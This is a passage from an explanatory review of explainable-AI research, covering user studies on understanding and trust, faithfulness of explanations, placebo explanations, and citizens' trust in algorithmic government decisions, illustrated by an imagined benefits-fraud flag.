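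Little evidence was involved, because only three of the 25 studies had dealt with control. Haque and colleagues kept all three but classified them under other effects. They put the study of the drawing tool, whose users wanted to direct the work, under trust and usability. They put a study of online recommendations under transparency. In that study, users needed explanations that gave them a correct picture of the system before they could feel in control of it. The third study, classified under trust and understandability, proposed that people want explanations partly so that they can predict and control a system, especially when it does something unexpected. The researchers tested their framework with medical professionals.

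The change matters more for oversight. Suppose two officials see the same clear explanation of why the kitchen hand was flagged, and both notice that the tax record covers months when she was not on benefit. One can cancel the flag, but the other's software only allows them to send the letter. If a researcher asked both officials about trust, transparency, understandability and fairness, they might give identical answers, and the second might even find the software easier to use because it has only one button. The researcher would have to ask about control to discover that only one of them can correct the mistake.

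Even Laato and colleagues' definition would be too weak for this purpose, because people can feel in control when they are not. An agency would have to record whether officials can change an output, and whether they do so when it is wrong. That would be closer to XAI's usual goal of helping users "effectively manage" AI. Haque and colleagues instead propose a framework in which the four qualities influence the five effects, which in turn influence whether people adopt and use AI. If an official read a good explanation of a bad fraud model and stopped using the model, that would count as a failure to adopt it under this framework.

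Later reviews pay little attention to control. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) examined 121 user studies from 100 articles and counted 126 measurements of the explanations themselves. Three of these measured scrutability, or whether an explanation lets users correct the system's reasoning or preferences.

In *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025) list keeping people in control of AI-supported decisions as a goal for "data experts", who use machine learning for analysis or research. For "AI novices" they add responsible use, acceptance and a good user experience. Their novices include doctors and other specialists who know little about machine learning, so a benefits official would probably be one. It seems odd to make control a goal for the analyst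 and acceptance a goal for the official who signs the decision.

A more promising approach starts from what people do with an explanation. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI in education and medicine and created a catalogue linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Designers can use it to specify which action an explanation should lead to, then test whether it does. A benefits agency could start with the action "cancel a wrong flag" and work back to the information an official would need. But the catalogue is based on what a few people said they do, and none of them worked in a benefits office, so an agency would have to repeat the interviews with its own staff.

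### How far to rely on the review

Haque and colleagues say which features of explanations seem to help, but not how much. To answer that, a reviewer would normally calculate an effect size for each experiment, such as

d = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

Haque and colleagues write that some feature "enhances" trust and cite the relevant studies, but they don't pool the results, so a reader cannot tell how much trust rose or how often it failed to rise. A meta-analysis would express each experiment's result as d, the difference between group averages divided by the standard deviation, and then average these figures, giving more weight to the precise ones. For example, if officials who saw explanations rated their trust at 5.0 on a seven-point scale, officials who saw none rated it at 4.6, and the standard deviation was 1, then d would be 0.4.

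Nobody could have pooled all 58 studies, because some did not measure an effect. Brennen, for example, asked 60 stakeholders what they wanted from XAI, and Haque and colleagues classify the answers under trust and usability. Such interviews are useful to designers, but they record what people expect from explanations without testing whether explanations meet those expectations. The review reports these expectations and measured effects in the same terms.

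Findings of no effect are also easy to lose in a summary of this kind. Laato and colleagues report that in a 2019 experiment by Hao-Fei Cheng and others, clear explanations improved people's understanding of a system but not their trust in it. Haque and colleagues list the same experiment only under understandability and leave the trust result out of their discussion of trust. The two reviews also describe another 2019 experiment, by Yin and others, differently. Haque and colleagues say that trust rose and fell with the model's accuracy, while Laato and colleagues say that trust did not increase even when people saw the system outperform them. Both could be true, because a model can be more accurate than a person but less accurate than that person had hoped, but someone who read only one review would get a one-sided impression.

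The review by Haque and colleagues includes little research on government, placing only two of its 58 studies in e-governance. Dodge and colleagues tested whether explanations change how fair people think a criminal-justice model is, using participants from an online crowdsourcing site. Janssen and colleagues compared decisions made with and without explainable systems in a Dutch visa experiment. A few other studies in the review, on legal reasoning and university admissions, examine tasks close to government decision-making.

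Haque and colleagues code the visa experiment under transparency and fairness, which looks doubtful. On transparency, they take from it a suggestion that explanations could include facts such as age, gender and income. On fairness, they cite it, along with work by Binns and colleagues, for a general remark about the style of explanations. The only result they report from the experiment is that an explainable approach can lead to better decisions, which is a separate effect from transparency or fairness. It would be a mistake to count the study as evidence that XAI makes government fairer or more transparent.

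The coding is inconsistent elsewhere too. One study of digital pathology appears twice in the summary table, under both understandability and trust. The review is useful for seeing what researchers had studied by 2022, but it is a poor guide to how well explanations work.

Rong and colleagues come closer to answering that. They collected 97 papers with user studies from five years of leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction, and separated comparisons with a group that saw no explanations from comparisons between types of explanation. This matters because one type of explanation can outperform the others even if none of them helps users.

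Compared with no explanation, explanations usually raised perceived understanding, meaning how well people say they understand. Results were mixed for usability and for understanding measured by a test. About half of the papers on trust found that explanations increased it. Explanations did little to convince people that a model was fair.

Counting papers in this way gives a study with 12 participants the same weight as one with 1,200, even though a small study can easily miss a real effect. Researchers also used different measures. Some asked people whether they trusted a model, while others recorded how often people followed its advice. Rong and colleagues found that the two are often only weakly related, so people who say they trust a model may still ignore its advice.

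### Which gaps have closed since 2022

Haque and colleagues found no full standard for developing explainable systems, no agreed measures of their effects, and hardly any long-term work. They also found no studies aimed at people with low literacy, and few that measured the effect on experts. The two reviews from 2025 can be used to check progress since then, but they add only about a year and a half of research because both teams finished searching in early 2024.

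The gap in measurement has partly closed. Researchers now have several validated questionnaires for XAI, meaning ones that have been tested to make sure they measure what they are intended to. Mangold and colleagues recommend one for trust and another for satisfaction with explanations. Zhang and colleagues report growing use of the System Causability Scale, a questionnaire for users about the quality of an explanation.

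Most researchers still write their own questions. In the 65 user studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, only 4 of 28 questionnaires on trust, 5 of 18 on understandability and 1 of 15 on satisfaction with the explanation were even partly validated. Only 26 of the 65 papers asked users whether the explanation itself was useful or satisfying, although all 65 were about systems with explanations. When a study didn't ask this and people liked the system, nobody could tell whether the explanations contributed.

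There is still no standard for developing explainable AI. In 2022, Haque and colleagues found advice on designing interfaces and a question bank for identifying what users need, but no complete guide and no empirical work on complying with regulation. Advice on testing has since improved. Rong and colleagues suggest including a group that receives no explanations, publishing the study plan before collecting data, and recording behaviour as well as opinions. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues were still calling for common reporting standards. None of this work specifies what an adequate explanation must contain in a benefits system.

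Research on experts has grown the most. Thirty-one of the 65 papers in Mangold and colleagues' review included subject experts, and Zhang and colleagues counted 35 studies that did. The term "expert" is broad and covers biologists, doctors, nurses and experienced video-game players. The samples are often tiny. Rong and colleagues mention one study with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists. Like caseworkers, doctors know their field better than they know statistics, but a doctor can usually examine the patient again, while a caseworker may have only the file.

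Long-term research has barely begun. Zhang and colleagues identify one field experiment among their 121 studies, and its participants used the system for four days. An official who works with a fraud model for several years may learn which of its reasons are worth checking, or may stop reading them. A single laboratory session can't show which will happen, and it will tend to make explanations look more useful than they would be in daily work, because participants have a fresh case and nothing else to do.

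Researchers have rarely studied how explanations work for people with low literacy. Haque and colleagues found no study that targeted them, and later reviews suggest little improvement. Only four of the 126 measurements that Zhang and colleagues counted concerned how readable an explanation was. Half of the 121 studies did not report participants' ages, and 87 did not report how much participants knew about AI, so it is often impossible to tell who took part. Many experiments also recruited through online platforms where people earn money by reading instructions and filling in forms, so people who struggle to read an official letter are unlikely to have taken part. This may be the most serious gap for a benefits agency, since some of its claimants will have low literacy.

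### How few explanations reach a test user

These reviews all cover studies that involved people, but most XAI research does not involve any. In the newest count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers in Scopus that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term in the title or abstract. Only 253 of them also contained a phrase that suggested testing or feedback by people. The team read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 (0.7 percent of the 18,254) had tested an explanation on people.

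The true share is probably much higher. The search for tests with people required a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of research, or "participants". Rong and colleagues, who did search for those terms, found 97 papers with user studies at nine conferences alone, so 128 for the whole field looks far too low. The 18,254 papers must also include some that applied an existing method and had no new explanation to test.

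Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search is imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent. Researchers who read every paper in a smaller sample have found higher shares. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five tested explanations with users. That is probably the better figure for papers that introduce a method, but it still means that four in five offered no evidence that anyone could use the explanation. Those papers usually reported how the algorithm performed and showed a few sample outputs. Some researchers argued that their method was explainable by design, so it needed no test.

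Some of the tests with people were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three specialists. Others recruited college students to judge explanations intended for pilots or doctors. In many of the papers, researchers simply asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained grammatical mistakes or faulty logic.

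## Do explanations help people understand and use the system?

Explanations usually make people feel that they understand a system better, but many experiments don't test whether people can predict the system's output or identify what would change it.

### Four measures of understanding

The simplest way to measure understanding is to ask participants how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand the admission algorithm", which records their perceived understanding. Testing whether they do understand it requires questions with right answers, and researchers mostly use three kinds. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) defines two of them. In forward simulation, a person looks at the facts of a case, often with an explanation, and estimates the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person changes one of the facts to get a different output. The third kind asks which inputs matter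 and whether they raise or lower the score.

Someone can give a high rating and fail all three tests. Suppose an official reads the SHAP explanation of the kitchen hand's flag. Her claim started at 10 points, her change of income added 35, her new address 15 and her missing form 10, which makes 70. The sum is easy to follow, so the official rates their own understanding at 6 out of 7. A researcher then asks three questions about the model:

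| Question | Official's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does a claim score if only the income changed? | 10 + 35 = 45 | 30 |
| Does a new address raise the score of someone with a steady income? | Yes, by 15 | No |
| Would the model still flag the kitchen hand if she had not moved? | Yes, at 55 | No, she would score 40 |

The official did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly treated the shares for one claim as a rule for every claim. The explanation included no warning against this.

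### Adding text to the charts

XAI software often produces charts that laypeople struggle to read. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether text written by a language model would help. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text for seven charts from methods such as SHAP and LIME, on subjects including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The 128 participants, recruited online in August 2026, saw all seven charts with the text and all seven without it, in random order. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they understood how the model behind the chart worked and that they trusted its prediction.

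The text raised average perceived understanding by 0.351 points, from about 3.6 to 4.0, and perceived trust by 0.255 points, from about 3.8 to 4.0. Only 75 participants passed all the checks on attention and honesty, but the results for those 75 were much the same. Truss and colleagues then split the effect on trust into two parts:

0.255 = (0.351 × 0.682) + 0.016

The figure 0.682 means that trust tended to rise by about two-thirds of a point for each one-point rise in a participant's rating of understanding. The product in brackets is 0.239, so perceived understanding accounts for about 94 percent of the effect on trust. The remaining 0.016 is too small to distinguish from zero.

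This calculation can't show that understanding caused the trust. Each participant gave both ratings at the same time, so a better general impression of the system could have raised both. The experiment also didn't test participants' understanding, so they may have learned a lot about the models or nothing. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding.

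The texts also gave participants other reasons to think well of the systems. The researchers had instructed the language model to end with how the chart helps real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards, which produced the largest gain in perceived understanding, included the fact that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 percent. That is a reason to trust the charts, but it doesn't explain how the model works. An agency that gave similar instructions for its fraud scores could end up promoting the system to claimants instead of explaining their scores.

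### When researchers set a test

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known experiment to measure both kinds of understanding in the same people. It showed 199 people an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. A control group saw only a list of the 15 facts the algorithm considered. Everyone else used one of four interfaces. Some displayed the calculation as a bar built up from the weighted facts, and others hid it. Some let participants change an applicant's facts and watch the decision change, while others offered only a fixed set of applicants.

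The quiz had 12 questions. Participants might have answered some of them from common sense, since anyone would guess that better grades help, so the researchers hid the names of three facts. They then asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. The averages work out as follows:

| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Perceived understanding, 1 to 7 | Minutes spent |
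|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Fixed applicants, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed applicants, calculation shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable facts, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable facts, calculation shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 |

Three of the four interfaces reliably improved scores, according to Cheng and colleagues' own figures, although they write that all four did. Letting people change the facts added about two correct answers, and showing them the calculation added about one. Yet showing the calculation did not reliably raise people's ratings of their own understanding, perhaps because it revealed how complicated the algorithm was. Participants who described themselves as more technically literate rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong,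 although the algorithm was only a weighted sum.

Those participants saw the true calculation, while a post-hoc explanation is usually an approximation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an explanation's faithfulness matters to users. In the study, 200 people saw unlabelled curves, each with a stretch highlighted as the explanation, and predicted whether a simulated AI would choose class A or class B. The AI chose A if one short stretch of the curve contained a peak and B if it contained a valley, but participants weren't told this. For one group, the highlighting covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, it was shifted sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

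| Share of highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so people with the two worst explanations had learned almost nothing, although more than a third of them thought they understood the AI. The group whose explanations were 85 percent faithful predicted 62.5 percent correctly, but this result is too uncertain to show whether slightly less faithful explanations do harm. Ratings were related to test scores only when the explanations were fully correct. An agency seldom knows how faithful its explanations are, so it cannot tell from users' ratings whether those users have understood.

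Even when the highlighting was perfectly faithful, only 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves, and many of the rest scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Some of the other 11 may have known it but been unable to put it into words, but an official who has to justify a decision in a letter needs to know the rule and be able to state it.

Officials know what income and rent are, whereas the curves meant nothing to Baer and colleagues' participants, but that knowledge may not help much. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human resources managers in Germany on a dashboard that ranked job applicants. Each manager saw the dashboard first without an explanation and then with one of three types: a list of important features, a counterfactual or a summary of the ranking criteria. Average ratings of the dashboard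 rose with all three. The managers also judged five factual statements about what the dashboard showed, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills, and could answer "you can't tell".

The summary of criteria lowered scores by about half a point out of five, whether managers rated their own knowledge of AI as low, medium or high. Counterfactuals lowered scores from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers with low self-rated knowledge. Scores improved only among managers with high self-rated knowledge who saw the list of features, rising from 1.98 to 3.35. That group had started unusually low, so part of the gain may be chance. Managers always saw the plain version first, so tiredness may explain some of the declines, but it would not easily explain why they liked the dashboard more while reading it less accurately.

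### What people read into a chart

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) identifies a likely reason for such errors. The researchers interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants correctly read what each explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when a question went beyond it. Instead, they made up an answer based on assumptions about how the explanation worked.

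One explanation was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if a single fact rose or fell. All nine participants used the curves to judge which fact had mattered most to the current score, and one picked the fact with the steepest curve. But a steep curve shows that changing the fact would change the score a lot, and the applicant's current value may have contributed very little. When shown a feature attribution, some participants made the opposite mistake and assumed that any fact with a negative share should be increased.

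More explanations did not solve the problem. When the nine people saw three kinds of explanation together, they tended to choose a favourite and treat the others as confirmation when they agreed with it. A chatbot that answered questions by producing another suitable chart left many misunderstandings uncorrected, because it never told people what they had misread. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a second chatbot that first explains why the current chart can't answer the user's question, then supplies one that can.

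They tested it on 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Six of the ten test questions could not be answered from the chart, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Nobody could use a chatbot during the test. People who had seen only a feature attribution got 49 percent right, compared with 62 percent for those whose chatbot only pointed out the chart's limits and 76 percent for those with the full version. On the unanswerable questions alone, that works out to roughly 37 percent with only the feature attribution and 73 percent with the full version. Scores on the answerable questions improved too, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time.

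This is among the more encouraging results in the field, and an agency could use part of it without a chatbot. The official who misread the SHAP explanation might have done better with one more sentence, such as "These points apply only to this claim, and a new address may not matter in another."

### Time, effort and too much detail

Better understanding took more time in both experiments with interactive explanations. People spent seven minutes longer with Cheng and colleagues' most successful interface than with the list of facts. People with the full chatbot took about 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot. The text in Truss and colleagues' experiment did not reliably add time, but the researchers did not check what readers had gained from it.

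Whether seven minutes is too long depends on the user. An official who works with one fraud model for years could spend an hour learning how it behaves and use that knowledge on every flag, but would not have time for a few extra minutes on each of two hundred flags. The kitchen hand gets one letter, so she has to learn how to read the explanation and use it at the same time.

Users generally want a short explanation with more on demand, which is an obvious compromise. However, *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, notes that explanations driven by users' questions require them to judge when they have understood enough. Baer and colleagues' results suggest that many would stop too soon. The chatbot experiment avoided this problem by making each person ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, which few claimants would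 do unprompted.

Giving everyone all the detail from the start can be worse. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. In the first, participants saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. Some were given a model that used only the two most useful facts, and others a model that used all eight. Some also saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed. Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it.

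People who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed best, while those who saw the weights of the eight-fact model guessed worse than people who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the worse guesses to information overload. They had not planned that comparison, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices, which makes a fluke unlikely. In both experiments, seeing the weights also made people less likely to correct a badly wrong price for one very unusual flat.

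Seeing the admissions algorithm's calculation raised scores even though it used 15 inputs, so eight inputs are not in themselves too many. The difference is probably how much arithmetic was left to the reader. Cheng and colleagues' bar showed the result of the multiplication, while people using the flat-price model had to multiply and add eight weights in their heads. A points score that an auditor finds easy to read could therefore still overload a caseworker, unless the screen also shows the sum for the case at hand.

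### People who find reading or numbers hard

Hardly any of the participants in these studies resembled a claimant who struggles with an official letter. Baer and colleagues accepted only people with a degree, and 89 percent of the participants in Truss and colleagues' experiment had a bachelor's or master's degree. The chatbot study required a desktop or laptop computer, which excluded claimants who have only a phone.

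Haque and colleagues (2022) called for researchers to compare text, pictures and sound among people with low literacy. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) proposes a way to measure how literacy and education affect how people read explanations, but leaves the literacy tests for later work. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) hypothesizes that numeracy affects how well people can interpret a model.

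A little evidence links education to understanding. In the admissions experiment, people with a bachelor's degree answered about one more question correctly than people without one, and the interfaces seemed to help both groups about equally. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) also found a link between education and how well people understood the stated content of an explanation. But education is a poor substitute for a reading test, especially among paid online survey takers.

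An agency therefore has to choose a format with little to guide it. Readers of a SHAP letter have to add and sometimes subtract. A paragraph from a language model spares them the arithmetic but gives them more to read. A counterfactual is short and needs no arithmetic, but counterfactuals confused the managers who knew least about AI.

The safest course is to test the letter on claimants, including some who need help with reading, and ask them what they would do next. The kitchen hand might call a SHAP letter clear and then say that she would post the missing form, which would not remove the flag. Judged by her rating alone, the letter would seem to have succeeded, although she had misunderstood it.

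## Do explanations make citizens trust government decisions?

Citizens who get an explanation of a government decision usually say they trust it more than citizens who get none. The increase is modest on average and varies a lot between experiments. Few experiments check whether the system deserved the extra trust. There is some evidence that an explanation with no content raises trust nearly as much as a real one.

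### A refused visa and a suspicion of fraud

A government can let outsiders inspect an algorithm, or it can explain in ordinary language why the algorithm produced a result. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, called the first accessibility and the second explainability, and tested how each affects trust. The hypothesis that they would affect trust came from research on procedural fairness, according to which people judge a decision partly by how the authority reached it. Even someone who loses may accept the result if the procedure seems fair.

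One scenario concerned a refused visa, where officials have little room for judgement, and the other concerned suspected welfare fraud, where they have a lot. Explaining the algorithm increased trust more than opening it to inspection did, which fits Burrell's point that most people cannot read published code. Publishing the code may still help a journalist or an auditor find a fault that a letter to the citizen would not mention, but measuring citizens' trust does not capture that benefit.

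The explanations increased trust in the human decision-maker as well as the algorithm. It isn't clear that the decision-maker deserved it. A letter with clear reasons may make the kitchen hand think better of the caseworker who signed it, even though software produced the reasons and the caseworker may never have opened her file.

The effects also did not hold in both settings, so an agency that has tested its letters on visa applicants can't assume that people suspected of fraud will react the same way.

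Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. Explanations raised trust there too. Unlike in the original, access to the algorithm also mattered, and transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion. FORRT's atlas of replications, on its page for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, lists the outcome as "mixed". That seems fair, because the results match on explanation, which matters most for XAI, but differ on access. With only one study in each country, nobody can say whether that difference comes from the countries or from chance.

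The pattern with discretion at least makes sense. If the law leaves an official no choice, the law itself is most of the reason for a refusal, so people have less cause to ask for an explanation than when the official could have decided differently.

Finnish researchers studied a related attitude, perceived legitimacy, which is roughly whether people accept a way of making decisions as proper. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments on automated decisions in child protection, with a representative sample of 3,245 citizens and 842 top-level public administrators. Perceived legitimacy rose when the algorithm was transparent and when a human kept discretion. Both effects were larger among the administrators. Because people like them decide whether to buy systems that explain their decisions, they may overestimate how much an explanation will reassure citizens.

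Participants in such experiments judge a decision about somebody else, or an imaginary one about themselves, so a refusal does not affect their ability to pay the rent. A person who has just lost a benefit may read the same explanation with much less goodwill.

### Advice from the police

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports two experiments, both with representative samples, that tested a mock version of a system the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations.

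The first experiment, with 717 people, compared procedural explanations, rationale explanations and both together. In the kitchen hand's case, a procedural explanation might be that the system compares her form with tax records. A rationale explanation might be that she reported lower earnings than those on record. Every kind of explanation raised trust, and people who got one were also more likely to follow the recommendation. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested directive explanations, which give people specific instructions for getting the outcome they want. The kitchen hand might be told to send payslips for March to August.

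The researchers conclude that any form of explanation for a recommendation strengthens trust. They suggest that citizens may be responding to seeing the government make an effort, regardless of what the explanation contains.

This finding is encouraging for a police force that wants the public to use its service, but it is a problem for XAI. If people trust the system more simply because they were given an explanation, the force could get the same benefit from one that is vague or wrong. The effect on behaviour makes this more serious, because a person who follows bad advice from the police may be worse off than one who ignores it. Police officers who receive recommendations at work can at least compare them with what they find on the street, while a member of the public may use such a system only once.

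### How much trust an explanation adds

The newest meta-analysis of the question is by Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.196 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Atf and Lewis call theirs moderate, though by the usual rules of thumb it is fairly small. Squaring it gives the share of the differences in trust that go along with differences in explainability:

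0.196² ≈ 0.038, or about 4 percent

For an experiment with two equal groups, the same correlation converts into an effect size d:

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.392 / 0.981 ≈ 0.4

This effect is the same size as in the earlier example, where average trust rose from 4.6 to 5.0. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the explanation would report more trust than a randomly chosen person who did not about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the explanation had no effect. An agency would notice a change of that size in a large survey, but probably not in its everyday dealings with citizens.

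Results also vary widely around the average. In the admissions experiment, explanations improved understanding but did not raise trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), by contrast, reports large gains among people who made simulated loan decisions with an AI's help. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that added context and 4.22 with an interactive one. The difference between no explanation and an interactive one is a d of about 1.8, more than four times the average in the meta-analysis. Some studies of counterfactual explanations have found an effect on trust, while others have found none.

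With this much variation, the average is a poor predictor for any one agency. But it does rule out the idea that explanation is the main source of trust in AI, as Atf and Lewis also conclude.

### What citizens already think

People also have opinions of AI and of government before they read the letter. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports results from a 2025 survey across OECD member countries, most of them rich democracies. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve each of six outcomes, and ratings of 6 or more counted as confident.

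| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The largest group, 35 percent of people, were confident of none of the six. The OECD labels this group "very skeptical", which is too strong because it also includes anyone who chose the midpoint or "don't know" for all six questions. On average, up to a quarter of the answers to a question were of those kinds. Many people in the group may have no view yet.

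Still, the order of the answers shows that people find it easier to believe AI will make government cheaper than to believe it will make government fair or open. XAI's supporters hope to strengthen the second belief, which is currently weak.

Explanations of individual decisions may not be the best way to build trust. Among the many attitudes the OECD compared, confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the best predictor of optimism about government AI. This is a correlation, and people who think well of their government on one question tend to do so on others. But it is reasonable for citizens to care about regulation, because they usually can't audit a fraud model themselves and need somebody else to do it.

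In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used an experiment in the United Kingdom to test how people respond to learning about the drawbacks of AI in government. They analysed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. In some descriptions, humans did the work. Others described AI doing it and listed the benefits. The rest described AI doing it, listed the same benefits and added a paragraph on one of three problems: government could become dependent on the AI, people might be unable to contest its decisions, or nobody could properly assess how it reached them.

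When people read only about AI's benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Part of this increase was almost guaranteed, because one of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and these people had just read praise of AI's practical benefits. But their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 7.

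Reading about any one of the three problems was enough to push trust below the level for human officials, even though the same text also described benefits. Among people who read that the AI was hard to assess, the sense of losing control reached 5.43. Between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

The experiment can't show whether explanations would restore trust, because none of its descriptions included an AI system that came with explanations. The paragraph on assessing the AI also mentioned data privacy, which may account for some of the drop. The results do show that a government can gain trust by advertising AI's benefits and lose it by being candid about opacity, so an agency that only wants higher trust scores has a reason not to disclose it.

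King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes a field experiment by Margalit and Raviv, published in the British Journal of Political Science, that compared how experience and reading affect people's views on the use of algorithms in government. In 2023 they hired American workers through an online job platform and asked them whether algorithms should replace people in public decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. Either an algorithm or a member of staff then assigned each worker to a well-paid or badly paid job rating experts' comments. For some workers nearly all the comments favoured AI, for others nearly all were critical, and for the rest they were about fashion. After the work, Margalit and Raviv surveyed the workers again.

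Among the 1,502 people who finished, having an algorithm as a boss made no difference to support for AI in government, even among workers whom the algorithm had given the worse job. People assigned their job by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had certainly noticed that their boss was an algorithm.

The comments changed people's opinions, and the change was still there four to seven days later. Support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building rose by 12 percentage points among people who read favourable comments and fell by 8 among those who read critical ones. Sceptics became more supportive of AI after reading favourable comments, so people were not just accepting comments that matched what they already believed. Views on parole and other punishments barely changed.

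These comments were general remarks about AI rather than explanations of a decision, and the workers stood to lose two dollars, not a month's income. Within those limits, the experiment suggests that people don't readily connect how an algorithm treated them with whether governments should use one. A benefits agency could send the kitchen hand an excellent letter explaining its decision, and her opinion of government AI might still depend more on recent news.

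### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known social psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed if she said she was in a rush. Almost as many, 93 percent, agreed if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason at all.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with software. Thirty people used a prototype diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations. Ten got real ones, which said, for example, that the app used age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake. The other ten got empty ones, which said that the app needed the details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

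| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row is more striking because it records what people did. Everyone knew that the mother disliked salad, but four people in each group with explanations picked it. Nobody in the group without explanations did.

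Each group had only ten people, and all of them had a background in IT. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that users would get the best result by following the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That gives no information about how the app works, but the promise of quality may have persuaded users to accept the recommended meal. Meal planning is also a low-stakes task. A person who has just received a demand for €7,000 might be harder to satisfy with an empty explanation.

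*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) similarly concludes that most explanations make users more satisfied, regardless of their quality. Its participants solved chess puzzles in which a computer recommended moves. An empty explanation read "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew from the recommendation itself. A useful one read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which a player could apply to the next puzzle. Satisfaction is not trust, but researchers often use both to judge whether an explanation works.

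Both teams want experimenters to compare real explanations with empty ones instead of with no explanation. That comparison would change how one reads much of the research. In the police experiments, every type of explanation beat no explanation, and the type made little difference. This result is consistent with the explanations working by informing people, provided they were all about equally informative, but also with their working as politeness. Including a group that received an empty explanation would have helped to separate the two.

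### When more trust is a good thing

Trust is an attitude people have, while trustworthiness is a property of the system or the agency. Trust is warranted when it matches trustworthiness, so that people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. An explanation that raises trust in both systems equally helps the agency but doesn't help citizens judge which system deserves their trust.

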